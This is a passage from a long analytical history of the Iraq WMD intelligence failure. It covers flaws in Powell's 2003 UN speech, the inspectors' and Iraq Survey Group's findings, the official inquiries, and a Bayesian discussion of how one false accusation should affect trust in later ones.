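On 31 January the State Department's intelligence bureau sent Powell a scorecard on the draft speech. It rated the evidence for the arguments from one to five stars and marked 38 items as weak or unsubstantiated. Powell's team removed or reworded 28 of them and kept ten, according to figures in the Los Angeles Times' *Flaws Cited in Powell’s U.N. Speech on Iraq*.

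The bureau called the next draft "vastly improved" on 3 February, but it still had objections. Four of the problems it listed remained in the speech:

- Powell repeatedly presented informants' reports as fact, with phrases such as "we know that".
- He said that Iraqi agents were driving key files around the countryside to keep them from inspectors.
- He said that a missile brigade had dispersed warheads containing biological agents.
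- He said that Iraq's aluminum tubes met far stricter tolerances than comparable American rockets. The bureau had pointed out that an American rocket, the Mark 66, used the same alloy and had similar tolerances.

The bureau gave five stars, its mark for a "smoking gun", to the unresolved questions about Iraq's past weapons, which were largely the gaps in the material balance. It also did not challenge the claim about mobile biological laboratories, the most vivid in the speech.

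Officials at the CIA knew of the doubts about the laboratories. The Defense Department officer who had met Curveball, the main informant on them, read that part of the draft two or three days before the speech. On 4 February he wrote to the deputy head of the agency's Iraq task force, raising doubts about all four informants Powell would cite and describing one as a known fabricator. The deputy replied that "this war's going to happen regardless of what Curve Ball said or didn't say", but invited the officer to discuss his concerns. They met that evening, and the deputy took no further action. The deputy later said that the agency's analysts had heard these objections many times.

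Another officer knew of the Defense Intelligence Agency's warning about the fabricator and attended two of the drafting meetings, but he did not realize that the speech relied on the same man.

### What the Council could check

In *This Body Places Itself In Danger of Irrelevance*, Powell (2003) told the Council that "every statement I make today is backed up by sources, solid sources". He spoke for more than an hour, with CIA director George Tenet sitting behind him.

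Colin Powell played three intercepted calls between Iraqi officers. A delegate who knew Arabic could check the translation, but had to trust the United States about who was speaking and when. In the first call, two officers worried that inspectors would see a "modified vehicle", and one said, "We evacuated everything." The State Department's analysts considered this almost conclusive evidence that Iraq was hiding a forbidden vehicle. But they thought the vehicle was probably connected to anti-aircraft missiles, so the call was poor evidence of chemical or biological weapons.

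Powell changed the meaning of the second call. It dated from 30 January, two weeks after inspectors had found twelve empty chemical warheads and Iraq had promised to look for more. By his account, headquarters told an officer in the field to "clean out all the areas, the scrap areas, the abandoned areas" and added, "Make sure there is nothing there." The Intercept's *Lie After Lie* (2018) compares the speech with the State Department's own translation, in which the order was to "inspect the scrap areas and the abandoned areas". The translation does not mention cleaning out the areas or making sure that nothing was there. The journalist Bob Woodward also reported that Powell had added his own interpretation to the rehearsed script.

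An army trying to find old munitions before the UN did would likely order inspections. American investigators learned after the war that on 25 January an Iraqi official had warned commanders that the government would hold them responsible for any forbidden weapons in their units. Powell also quoted an order to destroy the message after carrying out its instructions, which The Intercept does not dispute. That order sounds furtive, but it doesn't show that the unit had anything to hide.

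In the third call, one commander told another to remove the expression "nerve agents" from wireless instructions. Powell said this confirmed that Iraq had such agents. The commander might equally have been trying to clear an outdated phrase from old instructions before inspectors read them.

Delegates had to take even more on trust with the satellite pictures, which Powell admitted were hard for him to interpret. He showed an ammunition depot at Taji and said four bunkers there held chemical munitions, citing special guards and a decontamination truck nearby. In a later picture the truck had gone and UN vehicles were arriving, but delegates could not see what had been in the bunkers. The State Department's analysts had cautioned that the supposed decontamination vehicles were water trucks with legitimate uses.

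Another picture showed trucks at Iraq's Amiriyah vaccine institute two days before inspections resumed, which Powell called "something we almost never see" there. Testing that claim required a long series of earlier pictures. An analyst at the US government's imagery agency had studied such a series and thought the traffic was routine, but the agency had no procedure for independently reviewing the disagreement. The agency maintained that the traffic was unusual, and nobody told Powell about the dispute.

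Powell had no photographs of the mobile laboratories, so he showed drawings based on the informants' descriptions. An expert could judge from these whether the machinery looked workable, but not whether Iraq had built it. Powell said that Iraq had at least seven mobile factories on perhaps 18 trucks, and asked the Council to imagine finding them among the thousands of trucks on Iraqi roads. This made the claim almost impossible to disprove, because he had explained in advance why inspectors would find nothing.

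Powell presented many other claims without an exhibit and attributed them to unnamed people. The Council could not tell who these people were or whether several of them were repeating one rumor. He cited "sources" for the story that the missile brigade had hidden its warheads in palm groves, but the CIA could later produce only one report. He had more support for his statement that informants had reported Saddam Hussein authorizing commanders to use chemical weapons, because several reports did contain that claim. Powell then argued that Saddam would not give such orders unless he had the weapons, but that reasoning depended on the reports being true.

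Powell also relied on informants and prisoners for his claim that Iraq had links to al-Qaeda. He named the militant Abu Musab al-Zarqawi 21 times, according to Breslow, though in 2016 Powell remembered the subject as "almost a passing reference".

Powell said that about 2,000 pages of documents found by inspectors in an Iraqi nuclear scientist's home were "dramatic confirmation" that Iraq was hiding its files. The documents were one piece of physical evidence the inspectors could check, because they already had them. ElBaradei of the IAEA told the Council on 14 February that the documents concerned activities and sites the agency already knew about and that they did not change its conclusions.

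Powell's most famous exhibit was a small vial, which he held up to show how little dry anthrax had shut down the US Senate in 2001. It was not evidence about Iraq. UN News' *Stories from the UN Archive* (2024) describes the contents only as a beige, powder-like substance. His figures were easier to check because they came from the UN. Its inspectors had estimated that Iraq could have made 25,000 litres of anthrax, about three times what it declared. Powell said correctly that Iraq had not verifiably accounted for "even one teaspoonful", but then said there was "no doubt" that it had biological weapons.

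### How the wording hardened

Some of the speech's certainty came from the NIE, and some appeared during drafting. Two of the following examples concern Al Musayyib, a suspected chemical weapons depot.

| Subject | What the intelligence supported | What Powell told the Council |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical stocks | Iraq "probably" had at least 100 tonnes and possibly 500, although the agencies had "little specific information" | "Our conservative estimate" was 100 to 500 tons |
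| Shipments at Al Musayyib | Possible movements of chemical weapons, in spring 2002 only | Iraq had used the site to ship chemical weapons "for at least three years" |
| Bulldozed ground at Al Musayyib | A common precaution against fire at ammunition depots, which could also hide evidence | Iraq had removed the topsoil "in order to conceal chemical weapons evidence" |

The three-year figure came from a sentence the CIA had supplied about signs of "movement activity" at the site as early as 1999. According to the CIA, State Department speechwriters turned this into a claim that chemical weapons had been moved for three years.

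Powell also said an informant had confirmed that chemical weapons were moving through Al Musayyib when a satellite photographed the site in May 2002. The informant's report covered August to November and described only possible chemical weapons materials. Powell therefore presented evidence from different months as independent confirmation of one event.

Powell's comparison of magnets in the nuclear section was misleading in another way. He said that the magnets Iraq wanted to manufacture weighed the same as those in its old centrifuges. Energy Department experts later explained that the old magnets of that weight were made of a stronger alloy. The weight was also irrelevant, because the old centrifuge was much wider than the aluminum tubes and needed different parts.

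### The replies that day

The foreign ministers of France, Russia, China and Germany all wanted the inspectors to test Powell's evidence. In the statements published with Powell's speech, none of the four called it false.

- France's Dominique de Villepin said that Powell had raised questions that "deserve to be explored". He proposed strengthening the inspections and posting a permanent UN disarmament coordinator to Iraq, but did not rule out force as a last resort.
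- Russia's Igor Ivanov wanted experts to begin studying the material immediately. He noted that Resolution 1441 set no timetable for completing the inspections, and offered an aircraft to help with them.
- China's Tang Jiaxuan asked every country with evidence to give it to the inspectors, who could evaluate it on the spot. The Council should then decide what to do on the basis of their results.
- Germany's Joschka Fischer said that the findings partly matched his government's own information.

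Fischer's remark was weaker evidence than it sounded coming from a government that opposed the war. Germany's intelligence service had supplied the Curveball reports to the United States, so any German information about mobile laboratories may also have come from Curveball.

Iraq's ambassador, Mohammed Aldouri, dismissed the presentation as "utterly unrelated to the truth", in the UN's paraphrase, and said that nobody could establish whether the recordings were genuine. He said the inspectors had visited 321 sites, including those named in earlier American and British reports, and had confirmed none of the allegations. Iraq's record made his denials easy to discount, but the inspection results could be checked without trusting him.

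Reporters asked Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, why the United States had not given the information to Blix privately. "It could have been done but they chose to do it this way," he said. Powell had told the Council that his government was giving inspectors all the relevant information it could. On 11 February Tenet told the Senate that the CIA had shared every site of high or moderate value, but it had not shared them all.

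American journalists were far less cautious than the Council. Gilbert Cranberg, a former newspaper editor, studied their coverage. The Nation's *Colin Powell and ‘The Power of Audacity’* lists some of the verdicts he collected, including "a powerful case" and "an overwhelming case".

### The inspectors' answers

When Blix returned to the Council on 14 February, his teams had found no forbidden chemical or biological weapons except a small number of empty chemical munitions. Powell had suggested that someone had tipped Iraq off about the visit to Taji, but Blix said he had seen no convincing evidence that Iraq knew in advance where inspectors were going. He also said that Powell's pictures of the trucks at a munitions depot were taken several weeks apart, and that the movement they showed could just as easily have been routine.

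Blix did confirm one of the American charges. An expert panel had found that Iraq's Al Samoud 2 missile could fly farther than the UN allowed. Iraq began destroying these missiles on 1 March, under UN supervision.

On 7 March Blix reported that Iraq had destroyed 34 Al Samoud 2 missiles, which he called a substantial measure of disarmament. His inspectors had looked for mobile laboratories and found no evidence of forbidden activity. He still wanted more from Iraq on the unresolved questions and estimated that the key remaining tasks would take months, not weeks or years. ElBaradei reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear program. According to the Arms Control Association, he also told the Council that the Niger documents were forged.

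The inspectors were finding evidence against some of Powell's specific claims about trucks and sites, though their reports did not show that Iraq had no weapons.

### Why no second resolution passed

On 24 February the United States, Britain and Spain introduced a draft resolution stating that Iraq had missed its final opportunity. They later added a deadline of 17 March. To pass, the draft needed nine votes from the Council's fifteen members and no veto from the five permanent members. Only Bulgaria openly supported the three sponsors. On 10 March President Jacques Chirac said that France would vote against the draft, and Russia also opposed it. The sponsors withdrew it on 17 March without a vote.

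Powell's speech did not answer the question that mattered most to the undecided governments. Cirincione (2003), an arms control specialist in Washington, wrote that day in *Powell Proved Deception, But Not Imminent Threat* that Council members hardly needed convincing that Saddam lied, but wanted proof that Iraq actually had chemical or biological weapons and an explanation of why the danger required an invasion when hundreds of inspectors were at work in the country. Cirincione thought Powell had clearly demonstrated only one new weapons capability, a drone's 500-kilometre test flight.

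Cirincione also wrote that most experts assumed Iraq still had some chemical weapons. A government could therefore believe much of the American accusation and still oppose the war, so the failure of the resolution is not good evidence that the Council disbelieved the speech. It is better evidence that the Council preferred to continue the inspections, and the reports of 14 February and 7 March gave wavering members a reason to continue them.

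### Powell's responsibility

Powell has maintained that the intelligence agencies let him down over the presentation. He told Frontline that Tenet and his team "had vouched for everything in it". The evidence supports him on the mobile laboratories, because the CIA did not pass on its officers' doubts and his own department's analysts raised no objection. He had also rejected the text from Cheney's office and cut or changed most of the claims those analysts had criticized. In a 2005 interview he said that some intelligence officials had known that certain sources were unreliable, "and they didn't speak up".

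The Intercept, relying mainly on State Department memos, argues that Powell "consciously deceived the world". In the memos, the department's specialists warned him about the claims concerning the files in cars, the missile brigade and the tolerances of the tubes, and he used all three. He did tell the Council that experts disagreed about the tubes, and the CIA had offered a different rocket for comparison. But he presented the comparison with American rockets as something he had observed himself as "an old army trooper", two days after his department's specialists had told him it was wrong.

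The Intercept also quotes Wilkerson's recollection that Powell wondered aloud how they would feel if American troops crossed Iraq and found nothing. The remark shows that Powell had doubts he did not share with the Council, but not that he knew the weapons did not exist. Greg Thielmann, a former official of the intelligence bureau, said he assumed that Powell had acted out of loyalty to Bush, though Thielmann had left the bureau in September 2002.

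Critics also fault Powell for his use of Hussein Kamal, the defector whose revelations he cited as proof that Iraq had lied about the nerve agent VX. Kamal had also told UN interviewers that Iraq had destroyed all its chemical and biological weapons, which Powell left out. When asked in 2006 whether he had known about this statement, Powell said, "Of course not!" The statement had been public before the war, so his staff could have found it, but nothing shows that Powell had seen it.

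Powell does not appear to have knowingly invented the threat. The State Department's analysts, who were his best-placed critics, also thought Iraq was hiding weapons. He was misled about Curveball, but that does not explain why he kept claims his own analysts had challenged, or why he added words to an intercepted call. On those points, there is stronger evidence that he disregarded warnings or went beyond the intelligence he had.

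Powell was slow to accept that the speech was wrong. "I am confident of what I presented last year," he said in January 2004, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Powell Defends Prewar Iraq View* (2004). That May he said that some of the sourcing had been "deliberately misleading" and that he regretted it. He later called the speech a "blot" on his record. In The New York Times' *Colin Powell Still Wants Answers* (2020), he explained why he had agreed to give it: "I knew I didn't have any choice. He's the president."

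## What was found in Iraq, and why the estimate was wrong

American commanders expected their troops to face chemical and biological weapons when they invaded Iraq in March 2003. A special unit followed the invasion force, searched suspected sites and found no such weapons. In May the Pentagon and the CIA created a larger team, the Iraq Survey Group, to find out what had happened to them.

### The search under Kay and Duelfer

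The group had about 1,600 staff, including British and Australian specialists, and worked from one of Saddam Hussein's palaces at Baghdad airport. A general ran the group, and a civilian adviser chosen by the CIA director guided the investigation. The first adviser, David Kay, had led nuclear inspections in Iraq in 1991. Charles Duelfer, who replaced him in January 2004, had been deputy chairman of UNSCOM.

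The investigators began with more than 500 sites that the US military and intelligence agencies had listed before the war as possibly connected with forbidden weapons, but looters had reached many of them first. Duelfer wrote in *Finding the Truth*, an article for the CIA's journal, that new tips about hidden weapons almost never proved right and that many came from swindlers hoping for a reward. Senator Carl Levin said at the hearing published as the Senate Armed Services Committee's *The Report of the Special Advisor to the Director of Central Intelligence* (2005) that the investigators had visited 1,200 suspected sites by October 2004.

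When investigators found no weapons at the sites, they turned to documents and people. They interviewed hundreds of Iraqis and gave senior prisoners written "homework" about how the government had worked. After American troops captured Saddam in December 2003, he talked to a single FBI agent for several hours a day over several months. Other analysts used the oil ministry's records to trace how he had spent his money.

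In the Iraq Survey Group's *Statement on the Interim Progress Report* of October 2003, Kay reported that his team had "not yet found stocks of weapons". It had found remnants of weapons programs, including a secret network of laboratories with equipment suitable for chemical and biological research, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament organization. Kay resigned in January 2004 and made headlines by calling the prewar assessments "almost all wrong" (Washington Times, 2004).

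Duelfer changed the question. He wanted to know why Saddam had built such weapons at some times and given them up at others.

### What the group concluded

The Iraq Survey Group's *Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI on Iraq’s WMD* (2004) presents Duelfer's findings. The following table draws on the report's key findings, which begin with *Regime Strategic Intent*.

| Program | What the group found | What Iraq could still have done, or what remained uncertain |
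|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Saddam ended the program in 1991. There was no evidence of a concerted effort to restart it | Iraq kept many of the scientists in state jobs, but its ability to rebuild the program steadily declined |
| Chemical | Iraq destroyed its undeclared stockpile in 1991. There was no credible sign that it made chemical weapons again | It could probably have produced mustard agent in quantity within three to six months. Nerve agent would have taken up to two years and needed imported ingredients |
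| Biological | Iraq appears to have destroyed its undeclared weapons in 1991 and 1992, and it abandoned the program in the mid-1990s | The group could not document complete destruction. Iraq could have restarted basic production within weeks or months |
| Missiles | There was no evidence that Iraq had kept any Scud-type missiles. It did build missiles that broke the UN's range limit | It had plans for missiles with ranges of 400 to 1,000 kilometres, but had produced none |

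The group also checked some of the prewar evidence on the ground. It concluded that Iraq had wanted the aluminum tubes for rockets. It investigated the eleven depots where analysts had thought trucks were moving chemical weapons and found plausible ordinary explanations for the activity. At Al Musayyib, the depot thought to have the strongest link to chemical weapons, it found there had been no chemical weapons activity.

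The finding that Iraq had no stockpile is well supported. The investigators controlled the sites, held most of the officials who would have known, and could read the government's files. Iraqis also had a financial motive to reveal hidden weapons, but nobody led the investigators to a stockpile.

The details are less certain. The account of how Iraq destroyed its chemical weapons in 1991 relies heavily on one Iraqi scientist, and the Iraq Survey Group could not examine all of Iraq's enormous stock of conventional munitions. Duelfer told the Senate that he could not definitively rule out hidden stocks or a transfer of materials abroad before the war, although he judged that no stocks remained. In 2005 the CIA published further findings from the group, which had investigated whether Iraq moved its weapons to Syria and thought an official transfer unlikely. Kerr's *Final Iraq Report Downplays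 Brain Drain* reported that the new material still supported the conclusion that Iraq had no banned weapons or active programs.

Duelfer's other main finding, that Saddam meant to revive his weapons programs once UN sanctions ended, rests on weaker evidence. Iraq had no written plan for this and no group of officials working on one. Duelfer relied on what Saddam's lieutenants believed he wanted, on Saddam's own remarks, and on spending. The budget of the state arms industry rose from about $7.8 million in 1998 to $350 million in 2001, but a government rebuilding an ordinary army would also have spent more on arms. Duelfer argued that investigators should not expect to find documents, because Saddam's officials survived by anticipating his wishes. That may well be true, but it makes the claim hard to disprove, much as the prewar belief that Iraq hid everything made it hard to disprove that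 Iraq had weapons.

Saddam's intentions became politically important once the weapons were not found. In January 2005 White House counselor Dan Bartlett said the Duelfer report showed that Saddam had kept "capabilities that could be turned on a moment's notice", according to Arms Control Today, the Arms Control Association's magazine. But Duelfer's estimates of how long Iraq would have needed to produce chemical weapons ranged from three months to two years. Levin had already complained that the administration was changing the subject from weapons to programs, and then to intentions.

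### Old shells and missing anthrax

Coalition troops kept finding chemical munitions in Iraq, all apparently made before the 1991 war. From May 2004 the Iraq Survey Group recovered dozens of shells and rockets. The most significant was an artillery shell that insurgents had tried to use as a roadside bomb, which held two chemicals designed to combine into sarin. The New York Times reported in 2014 that American and Iraqi troops had found about 5,000 chemical munitions between 2004 and 2011, many more than the "small number" Duelfer had described, and that some of the soldiers who handled them had been injured.

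These munitions prove that Iraq still had chemical weapons on its territory, some of them dangerous, and supporters of the war have cited them as proof that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. But they don't support the claim that Iraq had resumed production, and old shells scattered around the country are poor evidence of a reserve that the army meant to use. Duelfer's team found no credible evidence that any field unit had known of plans to use chemical weapons in 2003.

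The old shells found in Iraq do not necessarily prove that it made a false declaration. The investigators could not determine whether Iraq had declared the munitions they recovered or had tried to destroy them. Iraq's army had used more than 100,000 chemical munitions and could have lost track of others, so the country's initial declaration could have been incomplete without anyone intending to deceive.

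Iraq's account of its anthrax was probably more deliberately false. The Iraq Survey Group found that Iraq had probably never declared thousands of litres of the anthrax it produced before 1992. UN inspectors and US analysts had been right to think that the declared figures were too low. But the group thought there was only a very small chance that Iraq still had any of the undeclared anthrax in 2003. The material balance was evidence that Iraq had lied about past production, but US agencies mistook it for evidence of a current stockpile.

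### Why Iraq behaved as if it had something to hide

Iraq was concealing several things. Its intelligence service ran undeclared laboratories that tested poisons, mainly for its own operations. Its engineers worked on missiles that exceeded the UN limit, and its officials earned about $11 billion outside the UN's approved channels. Foreign analysts who suspected concealment were often right, but Iraq was not hiding a chemical or biological arsenal.

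The most popular explanation for Iraq's behavior is that Saddam was bluffing. Duelfer wrote that Saddam said he had been deliberately ambiguous about his weapons to deter Iran. George Piro, the FBI agent who questioned him, came to the same conclusion after Saddam let slip that he feared an Iranian invasion. An Iraqi general called the policy "deterrence by doubt".

Helfont (2023) disputes this account in *The Iraq War's Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood*. Samuel Helfont, a historian who has worked with the millions of pages of Iraqi records seized after the invasion, writes that scholars have found no trace of such a strategy in them. The general later withdrew the phrase, saying that Western news reports had influenced him. In a closed meeting in the late 1990s, Saddam told his leadership that people might think Iraq still had hidden weapons, but said, "We have nothing; not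 even one screw."

The archives are better evidence than what Saddam said as a prisoner, because they record what he told colleagues without knowing that Americans would read it. As a prisoner he wanted to shape his reputation, and claiming to have outwitted Iran suited him better than admitting he had failed to convince anyone that Iraq had disarmed. A bluff also requires some hint that the weapons exist, and Iraq had spent a decade denying that they did. Saddam may still have thought lingering doubt in Tehran was useful without having a policy of creating it.

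Fear of a coup better explains some of the obstruction. According to Helfont, the scholar Gregory Koblentz found that in 1991 Saddam gave the job of hiding weapons to the Special Security Organization, the agency that also protected him from his own officers. When inspectors later demanded a full account of the concealment, they were asking to look inside that agency. US intelligence had penetrated the inspection program, and Washington wanted Saddam gone, so he had reason to refuse even after the weapons no longer existed.

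Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist at the University of Oslo, describes a broader problem she calls the "cheater's dilemma". A state that has cheated and then stopped can fully clear up its record only by explaining how it cheated. Full disclosure proves that its earlier declarations were false and gives inspectors a reason to doubt the new one, so it may bring punishment instead of relief. If the state stays silent, it remains under suspicion but gives its accusers no new evidence. Disclosure is worthwhile only if the expected benefit of relief exceeds the harm from exposure.

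Iraq's leaders had several reasons to think that chance was small:

- An inspection led by Kay himself in late June 1991 prompted Iraq's secret destruction of its undeclared weapons. In August the Security Council responded to Iraq's cheating by demanding more intrusive inspections.
- In 1995 Iraq offered UNSCOM a bargain. If the inspectors reported favorably on missiles and chemical weapons, Iraq would "satisfy" them on biological weapons. It received a fairly positive report and made a partial admission. Weeks later Hussein Kamal defected, which forced Iraq to reveal how much it had left out and embarrassed its supporters on the Council.
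- In 1998 UNSCOM found evidence that Iraq had put the nerve agent VX into missile warheads, contrary to its declarations. Duelfer wrote that Baghdad now saw cooperation as "a trap, not a path to ending sanctions".

Saddam said Iraq's only choice was "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". According to Helfont, American and UN officials helped create this dilemma, because they treated each Iraqi admission as further proof of bad faith and pressed harder. But the dilemma began with Iraq's decision to cheat in 1991, and the inspectors could hardly have accepted each new declaration as final when the previous ones had been false.

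The cheater's dilemma explains the 1990s better than it explains the final months. By late 2002 Saddam faced an invasion and had a much stronger reason to convince people that Iraq had disarmed. He let the inspectors return and gave them access to almost any site they wanted, yet Iraq's 12,000-page declaration still contained old falsehoods. Some of the officials responsible for the biological program kept up a false account of how they had destroyed the bulk agent, and did not admit that it was false until several months after the war. Braut-Hegghammer also found that Saddam's government had trouble communicating its policies to lower-ranking officials, who contradicted it in what they said and did. Some of his closest advisers were themselves unsure whether Iraq had such weapons. Such a government could not easily have produced a complete declaration, even with its survival at stake.

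The captured records also change how some seemingly damning evidence should be interpreted. In intercepted messages, Iraqi officers ordered a site cleaned up before an inspection. Helfont writes that they were worried residue from a program that had ended long before would produce a false positive.

### What the official inquiries could examine

Official investigators in the United States and Britain spent more than a decade examining the failure. The Senate Intelligence Committee reported on it in 2004 and again in 2008. A commission appointed by President Bush and led by the judge Laurence Silberman and the former senator Charles Robb reported in 2005. In Britain, Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, led a review in 2004, and Sir John Chilcot's much longer inquiry reported in 2016.

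| Inquiry | What it examined | What it concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Senate, 2004 | The prewar intelligence and how the agencies produced it. It left officials' use of the intelligence for later | The evidence did not support most of the main judgments in the October 2002 estimate, or the agencies had overstated them. There was no evidence that officials had pressured analysts to change their views |
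| Butler, 2004 | British intelligence on the weapons, including secret papers, but not the decision to go to war | The government's September 2002 dossier went to the outer limits of the intelligence and did not make the weaknesses clear. Nobody had deliberately distorted the evidence |
| Silberman–Robb, 2005 | US intelligence files, including the president's daily briefing articles on Iraq's weapons, but not how policymakers used them | The agencies had collected too little, tested it badly and hidden their uncertainty. Political pressure was not the cause |
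| Senate, 2008 | Public statements by senior US officials, compared with the intelligence they had | The intelligence broadly supported most claims about weapons, but officials had left out the disagreements. It did not support claims of a partnership between Iraq and al-Qaeda |
| Chilcot, 2016 | British policy on Iraq from 2001 to 2009, including the decision to go to war | The government had presented the threat with unjustified certainty, and the war was not a last resort |

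Much of the apparent disagreement between the inquiries comes from their different scopes. The Silberman–Robb commission could read every document the agencies had used and interviewed hundreds of officials, so its opinion of the analysts is credible. But it had no authority to judge what the White House did with their work, so the fact that it did not criticize the president's speeches does not clear him. Butler's review, the Senate's second report and Chilcot's inquiry compared public claims with the intelligence, and each found that its country's government had made the evidence sound firmer than it was.

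In 2008, the Senate committee criticized officials much more strongly on terrorism than on weapons, where they had mostly repeated what the intelligence agencies wrongly believed. People often simplify these findings. For example, the summary in The Black Vault's online document collection, *Iraq Weapons of Mass Destruction*, states that the committee found the administration "misrepresented the intelligence and the threat from Iraq".

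### Whether politics shaped the intelligence

Politicization means shaping intelligence judgments, or their public presentation, to fit a policy. The inquiries mostly looked for direct pressure, such as an official ordering an analyst to change a conclusion, and did not find it. According to the commission's *Case Study*, analysts "universally asserted" that political pressure had never caused them to change a judgment.

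Paul Pillar, the US intelligence official responsible for the Near East from 2000 to 2005, thinks this was too narrow a test. In a 2006 article in Foreign Affairs, he argued that the administration had already decided on war and used intelligence to justify the decision. Analysts knew which answers their superiors would welcome, and could lean toward them without being ordered to or even noticing.

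The political scientist Joshua Rovner makes a similar case in an essay for the Foreign Policy Research Institute. He distinguishes direct politicization from the indirect kind, in which officials send subtle signals about the conclusions they want and how they will reward them. Repeated questions on the same subject can have this effect. Rovner notes that until mid-2002, American and British analysts admitted how little they knew. That summer their governments began to build a public case, and the estimates became more alarming without enough new information to explain the change. For example, the upper estimate for Iraq's chemical stocks increased without any new information.

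Rovner also argues that politicization discouraged the agencies from changing their minds, because revising their published judgments would have meant admitting a public mistake. He cites Naji Sabri, Iraq's foreign minister, whom French intelligence had recruited. Sabri reported through intermediaries that Iraq had no mobile biological laboratories. When a CIA officer asked for a meeting at headquarters to discuss this, he was turned away and told, "It's about regime change." Sabri's secondhand denial was weak evidence, but an agency trying to find the truth would have followed it up.

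The timing is also evidence against pressure as the main cause. Curveball told his story to the Germans in 2000 and 2001, and the CIA adopted its theory about the tubes in 2001, well before the campaign for war in the summer of 2002. Foreign intelligence services also believed that Iraq had banned weapons, and the White House had far less influence over them. Pressure cannot explain where the mistaken beliefs came from, though it could explain why analysts stated them more firmly in 2002 and did not revise them in early 2003, when the inspectors began to report from inside Iraq.

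Neither side can easily prove its case about these later errors. Asking analysts whether they felt pressure is a good way to detect threats, but it can easily miss influence they may not have noticed. But if unconscious influence counts, almost any mistake that suited the government can look politicized. Some of the best evidence for indirect pressure comes from the Energy Department analyst, who admitted that his department was reluctant to contradict the nuclear claim, although he too denied any direct pressure.

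There is much less doubt that the public case was distorted. The CIA's October 2002 paper left out qualifications that were in the classified estimate and played down its dissents. In Britain, Prime Minister Tony Blair called the intelligence "extensive, detailed and authoritative" on the day he published the September dossier. One of his press officers had advised colleagues, "The more we advertise that unsupported assertions…come from intelligence, the better." Rovner treats the drafting of the dossier as politicization. Chilcot's inquiry found no evidence that Blair's office had improperly influenced the text, but found that Blair had expressed more certainty than the intelligence justified. A politician can therefore mislead the public even with an estimate that analysts wrote honestly, and in 2002 the estimate was also wrong.

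### Whether better analysis would have found the truth

Robert Jervis, a political scientist who studied intelligence failures, argued that analysts could have avoided most of these errors and still reached the wrong conclusion. Careful analysts, he thought, would have been much less confident but would still have judged that Iraq probably had some banned weapons. Iraq had used such weapons, lied about them and endured years of sanctions without proving that they were gone. The correct explanation, that Saddam had secretly destroyed the weapons and then failed to prove it, would have seemed far-fetched in 2002.

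The Silberman–Robb commission partly agreed. It wrote that doubts would have remained even if American spies had recruited one of Saddam's few confidants, but that the agencies "could and should have come much closer" to the truth. If the evidence that analysts had good reason to distrust in October 2002 is removed, the results differ for each type of weapon.

Jervis's argument works best for chemical weapons. Without the truck sightings and the weak informants, analysts would still have had Iraq's history, its obstruction and thousands of missing bombs as evidence. They could reasonably have concluded that Iraq probably kept some old weapons, but not that it had resumed production. The Defense Intelligence Agency had already admitted that it had no reliable information on production.

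The claim that Iraq had biological weapons depended largely on Curveball. Without him, the agencies would probably have returned to their earlier position that Iraq could have them, which would have changed their conclusion as well as their confidence. The nuclear judgment would have changed most. The IAEA had no unresolved disarmament questions when it left in 1998, and there was little evidence of a revived program apart from the tubes and the claims about uranium from Niger. The State Department's analysts had the same intelligence as the other agencies and saw no compelling case at the time that the program had been revived.

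Jervis's conclusion is also less secure for March 2003 than for October 2002, because inspectors had by then been working in Iraq for more than three months. Suppose a careful analyst began 70 percent sure that Iraq had chemical weapons, and gave the inspectors a 50 percent chance of finding them by March if they existed. When the inspectors found no stocks, his confidence should have fallen to about 54 percent (0.35 ÷ 0.65). If he had given them a 75 percent chance, it should have fallen to about 37 percent, and he should have concluded that Iraq probably had none. An analyst who assumed that Iraq could hide everything would have stayed at 70 percent however long the inspectors searched.

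The percentages are invented, but the last analyst resembles the real ones. According to Rovner, neither the American nor the British agencies seriously reconsidered their main assumptions after the inspectors returned. After a careful review in March, they might still have thought that Iraq had some chemical weapons, since the inspectors had not finished. But the nuclear claim would have been much harder to defend after ElBaradei's report that month.

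An estimate that expressed more doubt might not have prevented the war. Pillar believes that intelligence did not drive the decision, and according to Powell, Bush had chosen military action by mid-January. Such an estimate would have mattered more to the members of Congress who voted on the war in October 2002, and to Powell when he prepared his speech.

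## How one false accusation affects belief in the next

After 2003, anyone who heard the United States accuse a state of hiding weapons had a reason to doubt the accusation. The strength of that reason depends on how often the United States is wrong and why it was wrong about Iraq. The Iraq accusation justifies only a modest reduction in trust if it is counted simply as one mistake.

### The arithmetic of an accusation

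Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. An audience that hears an accusation needs three numbers to apply it:

- *p* is the probability, before the accusation, that the accused state has a hidden stock.
- *g* is the share of guilty states that the accuser accuses.
- *i* is the share of innocent states that it accuses.

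The probability that the accused state is guilty is then

(*p* × *g*) ÷ (*p* × *g* + (1 − *p*) × *i*)

"Innocent" here means only that the state has no hidden stock. Iraq was innocent in that sense in 2003, although its declarations contained falsehoods.

In an invented example, 20 of 100 states have a hidden stock of WMD. The accuser charges 16 of these 20 states (80 percent) and 8 of the 80 innocent ones (10 percent). Since 16 of the 24 accused states are guilty, an accusation should raise an audience's belief that a state is guilty from 20 percent to 67 percent. If the audience thinks the accuser charges 40 percent of innocent states, it will expect 32 of 48 accusations to be false, and its belief should rise to only 33 percent.

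One error is not enough to move a reasonably confident audience from the higher figure to the lower one. Suppose the audience holds its 10 percent estimate as firmly as if it had seen the accuser charge one of ten innocent states. Iraq then becomes the eleventh innocent state and the second to be falsely accused, which raises the rate to 2 in 11, or about 18 percent. A new accusation would now raise belief in the charge from 20 percent to 52 percent. It would take five false accusations in a row, counting Iraq, to bring the rate to 40 percent.

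One error could greatly change the view of an audience with almost no settled opinion of the accuser. Other audiences would react as strongly only if they also inferred that Iraq revealed a problem with the accuser's motives or methods that will produce more false accusations. Either problem is possible, but they justify doubt about different accusations. If American leaders lied to justify a war, their audience should be most suspicious when they want another war, and much less so when an accusation is inconvenient for them. If the intelligence agencies used bad methods, the audience should look for the same weaknesses in later accusations, such as an informant nobody can question or a gap in the records treated as evidence of a stockpile.

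The agencies' claims about different Iraqi weapons were not independent, so they are better counted as one false accusation that exposed several bad methods, rather than as several false accusations.

An accuser can also learn from a mistake. If it became more cautious after Iraq and now accused only 60 percent of guilty states and 5 percent of innocent ones, an accusation would raise belief in a state's guilt from 20 percent to 75 percent, higher than it would have before the error. But outsiders cannot easily see whether an intelligence agency has changed its methods, so they may trust its accusations less even if they have become more reliable.

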